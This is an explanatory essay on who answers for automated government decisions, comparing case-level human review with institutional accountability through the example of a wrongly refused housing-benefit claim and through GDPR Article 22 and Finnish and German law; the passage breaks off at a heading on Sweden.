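# Institutional accountability in place of a human decision-maker in each case

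## What accountability means when no person decides the case

An automated decision is a decision about a person that takes effect without a human deciding or approving the individual case. Tax authorities issue assessments this way, banks turn down loan applications, online platforms suspend accounts, and benefits agencies grant and refuse claims. Many laws require a person to look at the case before the decision takes effect, or at least afterwards if the affected person asks. The alternative is to let the software decide and hold the organisation accountable for the system through measures such as audits, appeal bodies, liability and public reporting. Supporters of both approaches appeal to accountability, but they often mean different things by it.

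Suppose a woman claims housing benefit in a month when her employer pays her some overdue wages. The agency's software treats the payment as regular income, multiplies it by twelve, finds her over the income limit and sends a refusal letter the same night. No official has opened her file, and none will unless she complains. Someone wrote the rule that multiplies by twelve, someone else decided to buy the software, a director approved its use, and a minister speaks for the agency in parliament. Which of them must answer for the refusal?

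The agency is invented, and its figures are simple on purpose. It decides 100,000 claims a year by software, refuses 30,000 and refuses 1,500 of those wrongly. One refusal in twenty is therefore a mistake, and the woman is one of 1,500 people who should have had the money. From outside, her letter looks the same as the 28,500 letters to people whom the agency rightly refused. (The software may also grant some claims wrongly. People who receive money by mistake seldom demand an explanation, and the example leaves them out.)

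### An actor, a forum and something at stake

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything they approve of in an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) proposes a narrower definition for the study of public bodies, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a single official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

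Bovens's definition is quite demanding when applied to the refused claim. "Income above the limit" is information, but an explanation would also have to include the fact that the software treated one payment as a monthly wage, and a justification would have to defend that rule for people whose pay is irregular. If the woman writes back that the wages were overdue and receives the same letter again, she has had no account in Bovens's sense, because he requires a possibility of debate.

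Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He does not require actual consequences, since a forum that approves of what it hears has still held the actor to account. He also avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against government and in many countries cannot formally punish anyone. The consequences may come from someone other than the forum that asked the questions. For example, an ombudsman's report can lead a parliament to press the minister, who may then press the agency.

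The woman herself is an awkward forum because she can question the agency but usually cannot pass a binding judgement on it or impose consequences. Bovens has a similar doubt about client panels and interest groups. He treats it as an empirical question whether they provide full accountability, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. Much therefore depends on whether she can take her case to a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court.

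The actor is no easier to identify. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, blame the person at the top for everyone below, make any one member answer for the whole, or judge each official by his or her own contribution. Bovens considers individual judgement the most morally adequate, but courts and administrative bodies often choose the organisation because they then don't have to work out who did what. Software did not create this problem, which also arises when six officials handle a paper claim.

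Responsibility is easy to confuse with accountability, and Bovens notes that French, German and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" to distinguish the two. The programmer who wrote the twelvefold rule bears some responsibility for the refusal even if no forum can question her, while a minister who did not contribute to the refusal may have to answer for it.

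Transparency is at most a precondition for accountability, because the agency could publish its entire source code and still have no obligation to discuss it with anybody. Consulting claimants' groups before buying the software isn't accountability in Bovens's sense either, because that requires the actor to explain its conduct afterwards. He admits that the line is thin in practice, since an official who expects awkward questions later will often behave differently now.

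Accuracy is also distinct from accountability. Suppose the agency improved its software until it wrongly refused 150 people a year instead of 1,500. That would be a large gain for the other 1,350, and perhaps a better use of money than any tribunal. But the remaining 150 would have only as many people to call on as before, which might be none. An agency could also answer for all 1,500 errors and keep making them, at least until some forum lost patience.

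### Where a person can stand

Software that decides claims usually has people around it, but the stock phrase "human in the loop" obscures how much their roles differ. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux (2026) classify these people by their causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process runs by default without her, but she can prevent, modify or override its output.

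A practical way to distinguish a case reviewer from a monitor who can intervene is to ask what happens when the officer is absent. A case reviewer decides or approves each case before the decision takes effect, so if the officer is away, no refusals go out. If refusals instead wait in a queue for a day and then go out unless an officer stops them, the officer is a monitor who can intervene, and in the officer's absence every refusal goes out, mistakes included. One influential scale of automation levels places these arrangements on neighbouring rungs, as if the second were only slightly more automated, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them.

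An appeal reviewer sees only the cases that claimants challenge. By the time she sees one, the refusal has taken effect and the claimant may be behind on rent.

Someone who only governs the system sets the income rule in advance, reads the error figures each month and orders changes, but handles no claims. Baum and Laux call the rule-setting anticipatory and the periodic review asynchronous, and they stress that both work on the decision process and cannot intervene in a single decision as the software makes it. If the governor discovers the twelvefold rule in March and removes it, April's claimants benefit, but the woman the agency refused in February still has nothing until somebody reopens her file.

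Requiring a person to approve each refusal can also be a formality. If the agency assigned one officer to all 30,000 refusals, she would face 120 on each of 250 working days, or four minutes apiece in an eight-hour day without a break. Baum and Laux would count her as in the loop even if she only clicked, but they would not call that oversight. Their definition of oversight requires a person with systematic preparation who is in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

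None of these positions amounts to accountability by itself. A case reviewer gives a tribunal an identifiable person to ask about a particular claim, but her answer may not be worth having. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, by Michele Loi and Matthias Spielkamp (2021), divides accountability into responsibility, answerability and exposure to sanctions. Answerability needs somebody able and willing to reveal the reasons and somebody entitled to demand them. The paper's example is a recruiter in a public body who ranks applicants with rating software. She was poorly trained, her managers encourage her to use the tool for everything, and she does not know that it is unsuitable for the post she is filling. When a rejected applicant asks for reasons, she truthfully replies that the rating looked like the fairest and most accurate method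 she had. Loi and Spielkamp hold that no reasonable questioner should accept this, and that blaming her would not achieve accountability either. Her managers and the software's developer may know more, but the applicant may have no right to an answer from them.

The example is a reason not to trust the case reviewer too readily. It shows how a person's answer can be hollow, but because it is a thought experiment, it doesn't show how often that happens.

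Loi and Spielkamp also object to singling out full automation. They argue that some human agent always controls the automation, and that a risk score that merely informs a criminal court may deserve more attention than the fully automatic translation of company news. They are right about the stakes, but the idea of an automated decision still holds because it concerns the single case. People chose the agency's software and wrote its rules, but nobody considered this woman's claim.

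### Answering for the case, answering for the system

Suppose she appeals. A tribunal makes the agency explain the refusal, finds it unlawful and orders payment. This is case-level accountability, in which a forum can make someone answer for the decision in one person's case. The agency pays her but doesn't change the rule. Nobody has the power to ask why the software multiplies single payments by twelve, and other people with overdue wages keep receiving the same letter.

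In a second version of the case, there is a parliamentary committee but no tribunal. The committee summons the director, questions him about the 1,500 wrongful refusals, rejects his explanation and withholds part of his budget until he replaces the rule. The agency is subject to system-level accountability, because a forum can make someone answer for how the organisation chose, built, ran and corrected its decision system. But the committee does not deal with individual files, and the law provides no appeal. The software improves, but the woman cannot find anyone who has to tell her why she got nothing or who could pay her.

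A dispute over individuals' own data can also lead a court to require information about a company's automated systems. Six Uber drivers wanted to know how the ride-hailing company's systems affected their work, including matching, pricing and ratings, and drivers brought a similar case against its Indian competitor Ola. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, published by netzpolitik.org, reports that in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld claims by the drivers and ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems.

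### The European default

The best-known legal rule in favour of human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them (EUR-Lex). Refusing a benefit claim clearly has such an effect.

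An organisation may still decide automatically if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a statute, Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards to that statute. The example agency, as a public body, would normally rely on a statute, so the woman's access to a human being would depend largely on what the legislature had written into it. The article also restricts the use of sensitive data, including health data, which any agency deciding disability claims would have to take into account.

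European data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, although the word "right" suggests that a person has to invoke it. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reads it the same way in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), which opposes a European Commission proposal to turn the prohibition into a permission with conditions. Under a prohibition, an agency needs an exception before it uses software to decide cases. If Article 22 gave people only a right to object, the agency could start and wait for complaints, which would give the least protection to the people least able to complain.

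Baum and Laux find a different weakness. The natural reading of Article 22 requires a person in the loop, so a perfunctory check, such as the officer with four minutes per refusal, can satisfy its wording. In Britain, the provision that replaced Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making*, now addresses this by treating a decision as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA*, as Baum and Laux note, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, so an organisation cannot safely assume that a human at a later stage takes its software outside the rule.

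The GDPR also imposes duties that extend beyond individual cases. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to tell people about such automated decisions and to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 24 requires the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, to take appropriate measures and to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation. The Article 24 duty applies to the agency whether or not anyone has complained, and would still apply if no officer ever looked at a claim.

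Can institutions such as courts, regulators, auditors and parliaments secure accountability for automated decisions when no person reviews the individual cases? And if they try, what do people like the woman with the overdue wages lose?

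## The argument for holding the institution to account

Supporters of letting software decide and making the organisation answer for it argue that officers who check a computer's decisions one by one rarely catch its mistakes. They add that requiring these checks does harm because it makes poor systems look safe and leaves junior staff to take the blame for them. They deny that people have a general right to a human decision-maker. They also think that when an agency decides claims in bulk, most of its errors come from rules, data and purchasing choices, which only the organisation can change. Several of the scholars below accept some of these claims and reject others.

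### Whether checkers catch mistakes

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism mainly concerns the case reviewer.

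Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the software's advice. Seven require a person's involvement to be "meaningful", but none of them defines the word. Green found the documents by searching legislation, scholarship and news reports, so the proportions can't be generalised to the world's laws.

His first objection is that lawmakers adopted this remedy with almost no evidence that it works. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, persists after training and even explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. Several policies recommend explaining an algorithm's results to the person who checks them, but in experiments explanations sometimes made people trust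 the algorithm more when it was wrong. American judges did override their risk scores regularly, but often to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Some evidence suggests that people can catch an algorithm's errors. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also cites experiments in which people did better when they had to form a preliminary view before seeing the software's. He leaves open how much human oversight can improve, but doubts that training and better design will be enough. Staff are being asked to correct an algorithm that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

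The example agency's figures show how hard that is. Suppose an officer reads all 30,000 refusals and reverses 60 per cent of the wrongful ones and 5 per cent of the rightful ones. She corrects 900 wrongful refusals but wrongly pays 1,425 people. Rightful refusals outnumber wrongful ones by nineteen to one, so she reduces total errors only if she is more than nineteen times as likely to reverse a wrongful refusal as a rightful one.

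Counting errors is a crude test, though, because a family that wrongly loses its rent money suffers more than an agency that wrongly pays a family. If one wrongful refusal counts for ten wrongful payments, the officer needs to be only about twice as likely to reverse a wrongful refusal as a correct one. This officer is twelve times as likely, and so does a great deal of good. Whether human review works therefore depends partly on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, which studies of accuracy cannot settle.

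Two papers from 2026 add to the complaint about nominal human reviewers. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for the practice of advertising a "human in the loop" without disclosing what the person does. It also notes that Article 22 leaves a loophole for nominal reviewers. It relies on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was the stronger partner, which is when an agency would be most inclined to buy it. A combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than an unaided official. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) covers software that carries out long tasks and keeps asking its user for permission. It describes users who stop paying attention to what they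 approve and who lose, through disuse, the skills they would need to notice a mistake. Much of this evidence comes from programmers, whose work is quite different from that of benefits officials. The paper also recommends that employers train and rotate overseers, and does not suggest dispensing with them.

### Who takes the blame

Green thinks human review is worse than useless, because it lets officials and judges approve systems that they would otherwise have to examine. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, and when it does, it raises the concerns about error and due process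 that led the court to insist on discretion. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all.

The Austrian Public Employment Service praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but told critics that its results were only a "second opinion" for staff to review. An agency that describes its software both ways can take credit when it works and blame staff when it fails.

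In a 2019 article, Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described the worker closest to the machine as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. Similarly, the worker absorbs the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the people who chose it.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The following year, the police chief said on national television that facial recognition had not failed and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent, and his department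 used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. Green concedes that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had decided that officers would work with this system.

The Detroit case is good evidence that leaders will blame their subordinates when they can, but it is weaker evidence for removing the subordinates, because that takes away a scapegoat without giving anyone else a duty to answer. If the match had led to an arrest with no detective involved, the chief might have faced harder questions, or he might have blamed the vendor, and the vendor might have blamed the quality of the photograph.

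### Green's alternative

Green writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". He wants the burden of proof to shift to the agency, in two stages.

The agency first writes a report justifying its use of the algorithm. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition and predictive policing, however accurate the software becomes. For other uses, the agency must show that the algorithm suits the decision. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must also produce evidence that the oversight works, from laboratory experiments first on lay people and then on the officials who will use the tool. After adoption, it should monitor how staff respond to the algorithm, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

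The public or an elected body then reviews the report and must approve the algorithm before the agency may use it. This follows a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish reports on surveillance technology and obtain the city council's consent at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes something like the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how it responded to them.

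He decides what role an algorithm may have by asking how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among outcomes in light of a person's circumstances. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the specific task, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. The tests must be stricter when the stakes are higher.

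| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

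Only one of the four combinations permits a decision without a person. Green adds that too much human involvement under that combination could make decisions worse.

A housing benefit with a fixed income limit seems well suited to institutional accountability, but the case of the woman with the overdue wages shows that it can be hard to classify. If the statute defines income as the total for the past year, a programmer can replace the rule that multiplies one month's income by twelve with a correct one, and nobody needs to exercise judgement. If the statutory test is whether a claimant can reasonably afford her rent, a person should decide the claim. Green also sets no numerical threshold for trustworthiness, so an agency that gets one refusal in twenty wrong could still say that its clerks used to do worse.

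The approval stage also has a limit, because it comes before the software has decided any cases. A council might debate the purchase for months without learning how the program treats a late payment. Green admits that getting the public to take part effectively is still an open challenge. His main reason for trying is that agencies and companies often ignore public concerns when the public has no authority over the decision.

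### Whether anyone has a right to a human decision

An agency that did all this might still wrong people if each of them had a right to a human decision. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines that possibility in *A Right to a Human Decision*, which begins with cases that support opposite conclusions. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error, and the mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, but in 2018 it gave up the tool under community pressure and returned to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

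Huq considers only decisions that governments make in large numbers and that have enough past data for useful predictions. These include decisions about welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing, but exclude many matters that courts now settle by trial. He then examines four grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and harmful effects on others. He concludes that none justifies such a right in general.

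The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese, sets out much of Huq's reasoning. Accuracy is a reason to prefer a human decision only where people are more accurate, and in many tasks they are not. People have a real interest in hearing reasons, but officials often give none. Police officers seldom give a written justification for stopping someone in the street, and the US Supreme Court seldom gives one for declining to hear an appeal. Huq also doubts that a machine's workings are harder to inspect than an official's mind. On dignity, he thinks a claimant may find it more humiliating to be judged in a few minutes by a powerful stranger than to receive a result from a computer.

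Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one, and people could enforce it in court. In statistics, a forecast is well calibrated if the things it rates 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Huq's use of the term also covers due process, privacy and equality. He denies that a person assessed with a flawed tool is therefore entitled to human review afterwards.

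The woman with the overdue wages would find this right hard to use. Her refusal did not come from a prediction, so calibration in the statistical sense hardly applies. Even if a court read the right broadly, the fault lies in how the software treats everyone with irregular pay, and her only evidence is one letter. To prove her case, she would need error figures that only the agency can compile, and it may not have done so.

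Coglianese mostly agrees with Huq but goes further: he thinks people may one day claim a right to machine decisions, at least where machines do better. As evidence that the public can come to like automation, he cites eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Its users are apparently more likely to return to eBay than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak support for automating benefits, because a refused claimant cannot turn to another government. Coglianese also accepts that people may still do better than machines with unique circumstances and fundamental choices of value. Green accepts that justice to the individual needs human judgement wherever a decision depends on ethics and context.

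Coglianese makes the institutional argument conditional on thorough testing of the software before use and repeated audits afterwards, to catch problems early. Without that work, a right to a better decision does not get a claimant a better decision than she has now.

### Managing errors in bulk

Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, made an institutional argument long before machine learning, when people decided cases on paper. In 1970 the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before the state cut off their benefits, and many lawyers hoped that hearings would make the welfare system fair. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), Mashaw replied that a hearing helps only the claimant who asks for one and need not change how the agency decides later claims. He argued that agencies owe claimants a working system of quality control that measures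 errors across the whole caseload and corrects their causes.

Jerry Mashaw's *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) developed the argument for institutional accountability in a study of the federal disability programme. He compared three ideals of fair administration: accurate and economical application of the programme's rules, a professional's care for a client, and the fairness of a courtroom. He was quite sympathetic to the first, which lawyers tended to despise.

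Mashaw was writing about human examiners, so his argument is not by itself a reason to replace them. But software changes the case for replacing them. Six tired examiners each make different mistakes, while the twelvefold rule makes the same mistake about everyone whose employer pays late. One correction can therefore fix all the later cases, but without it the rule will get every one of them wrong.

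Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies online speech, applies similar reasoning to platforms that remove posts and suspend accounts. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that moderation will always involve mistakes, so the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error are preferable. The same questions arise about the officer who rescues 900 claimants and wrongly pays 1,425. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, criticises the view of moderation as a court that hears one post at a time. Douek argues that regulators who think this way give users ever more notices, reasons and appeals, which produces "accountability theatre", and that they should instead examine the choices platforms make before any particular case arises.

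Her reforms include annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality assurance and audits, with a government agency to enforce them. She counts Meta's Oversight Board, which hears individual appeals, among the failures of the older approach.

Kate Klonick, also a legal scholar, agrees in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that moderation is systemic and that individual appeals often come too late and achieve too little. But she objects to the choice between old and new approaches. She says that the scholars Douek criticises never pictured moderation as a court, and that she herself wrote in 2018 that the vast majority of it was automatic. This is partly a dispute about credit. Her more important objection is that individual decisions remain part of the system because the people who run it learn from them. For example, after the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook's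 automatic filter missed altered copies of the killer's video. Teams of people searched for the copies around the clock, and their work led to a filter that was harder to fool.

The agency with the twelvefold rule could learn in the same way, provided that senior staff are willing to listen to its officers. An officer who sees the third late payment in a week may suspect a problem with the rule.

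Klonick also doubts that reports and audits will be more than theatre. She cites Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, which found that closer observation could lead workers to hide what they were doing. A platform that must file an annual plan may likewise learn to write good plans without improving its decisions. This is a serious problem for benefits agencies too. Her other main objection, the fear that a government agency would have the power to enforce an undefined standard of "quality" on citizens' speech, applies less to them. The statute already says who should be paid, and measuring a benefits agency's errors against it does not threaten anyone's freedom of speech.

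### The work that remains

These writers make a strong case that an officer with four minutes per file is a poor safeguard, and a reasonable case that most people most of the time are owed a good decision more than a human one. But holding the institution to account is a better arrangement only if institutions do the work lawmakers expected of the reviewers. At the example agency, somebody would have to notice the twelvefold rule, find the people wrongly refused because of it, pay them and explain the error to a forum that could object.

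The record in these sources is not encouraging. Detroit's police chief knew how often his system failed, and he blamed the investigation. Green rightly asks for evidence that human oversight works before anyone relies on it. Institutional accountability should meet the same burden of proof, but his article describes the Cambridge procedure without measuring whether it has kept bad systems out.

The agency's financial incentives make the premise harder to take on trust. If officers spent half an hour on each of the 30,000 refusals, the agency would need seven or eight of them full time. It saves their salaries as soon as it lets the software decide alone. Looking for wrongful refusals costs money, and each one found adds to the cost, so the agency has little reason to look unless a particular person has the duty to look and someone outside the agency can ask whether she has done so.

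## Naming who answers for an automated decision

Finland had to address who must check automated decisions, because section 118 of its constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Board members are responsible for the decisions they supported, and an official who presents a case to the decision-maker is responsible for the outcome unless they record their dissent. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of rights through an official's unlawful act or omission may demand that the official be punished and claim damages.

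Section 118 rests on the assumption that somebody acted. If six officials handle a paper claim, a prosecutor can ask each of them what they did with it. Section 118 still binds the agency's staff when software refuses a claim, but none of them has done anything to that claim.

### Two arrangements that failed in 2019

By the late 2010s the Finnish tax authority and the social insurance institution were deciding large numbers of cases by software, mostly on the authority of their own internal decisions. In 2019 the government proposed a law that would let the immigration service do the same wherever it could lawfully decide without hearing the applicant. The bill made the service's director general responsible for the procedure and for every automated decision. The government justified this by arguing that he ran the service, could decide its cases and could take over any case from a subordinate.

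The parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta), which examines whether bills comply with the constitution, rejected this arrangement in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019) as "only apparent and artificial". By naming the director general alone, the bill implied that no other official could be liable, which conflicts with section 118. It also left unclear which of his acts he would answer for, since the system would make the decisions without direct human control of each one. The committee noted that a criminal offence must be defined precisely enough for people to foresee what is punishable, but a director general who answers for whatever the software does could foresee little of this.

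The committee did not object to the aims of automation, but it held that software is unsuitable for decisions that require wide discretion. In immigration cases, it would accept automated decisions only where the service granted a request that affected nobody else, unless the bill defined other situations that required no discretion. It also told the government to stop proposing rules for one branch of administration at a time and to examine whether a general law was needed.

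In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees whether Finnish authorities act lawfully, came to a similar view of automated tax decisions. The tax authority had assigned responsibility to "process owners", who under its internal rules decided on matters such as nationwide working methods, the division of work and development. She found the rules too general to show who was criminally liable, or for what. She also found it unclear how the software had taken account of information that taxpayers had sent at the authority's request. She shared the committee's opinion that such indirect liability does not satisfy the constitution (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025, *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*). Commenting on a draft law in 2022, she recalled her regret that the tax authority had automated so widely without a proper legal examination (Eduskunnan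 oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi*).

The example agency could easily make the same mistake. If its statute made the director answer for all 1,500 wrongful refusals, he could truthfully reply that he had never seen any of them and that nobody had told him what he was supposed to do to prevent them. A criminal court would need to find an act or omission by him, but the statute would specify only his job title.

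### The law of 2023

Finland's general law took effect on 1 May 2023. Its drafters tried to supply the missing acts by dividing the work of automation into duties and requiring each agency to record who performs them. The law added a chapter to each of two statutes, the Act on Information Management in Public Administration and the Administrative Procedure Act, which Finlex, the state's legislation database, lists in English as *Administrative law* (2003). Chapter 8b of the Administrative Procedure Act covers which matters software may decide and what the affected person receives. Chapter 6a of the Information Management Act governs how an agency introduces and runs such a system.

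Finnish Customs is a good example of the rules in practice because it relies so heavily on software. In 2022, software made about 3.6 million of its roughly 3.76 million decisions, or 96 per cent.

**Which matters qualify.** An agency may let software decide a matter that needs no case-specific consideration, or one that an official or another member of staff has already considered. Most customs declarations need no such consideration. In some corrections to past declarations, an official assesses the case and proposes a decision, and the software confirms the proposal if the customer accepts it or doesn't respond by the deadline.

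Customs limits automation more than the statute requires. Its software only accepts what the customer has asked for, except in requests to invalidate an import declaration and matters that lapse because the customer did nothing. If Customs does not intend to accept a declaration, it hears the customer and an official decides. Officials also decide penalties. The example agency could adopt the same policy by having its software grant 70,000 claims and its staff handle the other 30,000, but it would then have to pay for the officers it hoped to do without. Under the Finnish act, it could also automate the refusals, provided that claimants could challenge them.

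Somebody has to use judgement to decide that a type of case needs no consideration. Mäntylä and colleagues cite scholars who point out that legal wording can conceal discretion and that the people who select and frame the rules also make choices, as the example agency's staff did with the word "income".

The software's decision must follow the applicable law and processing rules that people have written in advance. According to the government's explanation of the bill, this excludes systems that learn their own rules from data, at least from making the final decision. The agency must document its processing rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful, and must show how it has ensured that they do not discriminate unlawfully. The restriction also supports section 118, because if people wrote every rule, an investigator can in principle find the faulty one and the person who approved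 it.

Chapter 8b does not apply when software only assists. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) explains that a decision is not automated under the act if its system drafts it and an officer verifies and finalises the draft. If the example agency gave an officer four minutes for each refusal, these safeguards would therefore no longer apply, however little she did. She would remain personally liable under section 118 for whatever she signed, so she would take the blame for the system's errors.

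An agency must make and publish a formal decision before it puts an automated system into use. The Legal Register Centre, or Oikeusrekisterikeskus, makes a separate decision for each type of matter, as it explains in *Automated decision-making*. Customs has issued decisions for imports, exports, entry and temporary storage, transit and certain corrections. Each decision gives the reasons for using the system, the documents it is based on, the starting date, the name or office of the decision-maker and a contact for further information. Customs publishes the new version before it changes a process and supplies old versions on request.

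The old versions matter to anyone who wants an error corrected. For example, a claimant refused in February under a rule the agency removed in March needs the February version. Customs publishes its decisions in Finnish and Swedish, which some importers and exporters do not read well.

Chapter 6a obliges the agency to record how it divides the tasks. The government wanted these records to identify the people who prepare the system, decide to use it and control its quality. The record also protects these people, because nobody should be prosecuted over a duty they could not have known was theirs. Employees who are not civil servants carry the same criminal liability as civil servants when they perform these tasks, because many people who develop and maintain public information systems have ordinary employment contracts. Mäntylä and colleagues describe this as a rule for public-sector employees,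 so it may not apply to a programmer who works for a private supplier.

The agency must test the system before using it, manage its risks, monitor the quality of its results and correct the faults it finds. Customs gives staff some cases that its software could have decided, choosing them partly by risk and partly at random. Outside supervision is weak, because the board for public information management that oversees chapter 6a can issue few binding orders, and the drafters dropped some of the powers they had planned for it. An agency that wrongly classifies a type of case as needing no judgement might therefore go on doing so for years.

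**Notice to the person.** The decision must state that software made it and where to find the deployment decision. An ordinary Finnish decision must also name somebody who can provide further information, but the act drops this requirement for automated ones. The agency can therefore send a letter that names nobody, even though the act requires it to identify the responsible staff. Customs does include contact details. The woman with the overdue wages could look up the deployment decision, but she would first have to realise that the rule had caused her problem.

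If software refuses someone's claim, they must be able to demand a correction free of charge, generally within 30 days of receiving the decision. A person must decide this request, normally at the authority that issued the decision, and the claimant can generally go to court afterwards. The agency need not offer this route when software has granted a claim that concerns nobody else.

Separate tax and customs legislation relaxes the ban. Since January 2024, Customs may let software accept a request for review, but only an official may refuse one. This seems harmless to people whose requests are accepted, since they seldom want to speak to the official responsible. But officials who never see these requests lose a chance to notice that one rule keeps producing them.

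### Germany and the random case

Germany's rules for automated tax assessments guarantee that officials still see some cases. Since 2017, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to assess people entirely by software, provided that nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. A taxpayer can bring in an official by writing in the part of the return meant for additional information. A similar box on the housing benefit form would help the woman with the overdue wages. She could write "these are last year's wages", and an official would have to read it before the agency refused her.

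The tax offices use software to decide which returns need a closer look. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code calls this a risk-management system and sets four minimum conditions for it:

- random selection must send a sufficient number of cases to officials for a full check;
- officials must examine the cases that the system flags;
- officials must be able to pick out other cases for a full check themselves;
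- the tax authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its purpose.

Random selection can catch errors that a filter misses, because a filter flags only what its designers thought to look for. Nobody at the example agency thought to look for late wages, but if officials thoroughly checked a random selection of refusals, they would eventually open a file like hers. The German statute gives no figure for a "sufficient number", and how much a sample reveals depends on its size and on what the checkers do with it. The checks are also meant to ensure that tax is collected evenly and lawfully, so an official may be looking mainly for taxpayers' mistakes.

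Outsiders have some difficulty judging this, because the tax authorities are not allowed to publish details of the system if that could endanger the even and lawful collection of tax. People who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. Benefits agencies make the same argument about fraud controls. That argument is much weaker for the twelvefold rule, since honest claimants need to know the rule to challenge it.

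Outside tax, section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether the facts fit a vague legal term, such as an applicant's suitability for a post. The German rule restricts the kind of decision, while the Finnish one also restricts the kind of software. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that a German system could change as it learns from data, making its behaviour harder to predict, whereas people must define all the conditions in a Finnish one. Without such conditions, an investigator would struggle to identify the official who made a mistake.

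### Sweden's single line

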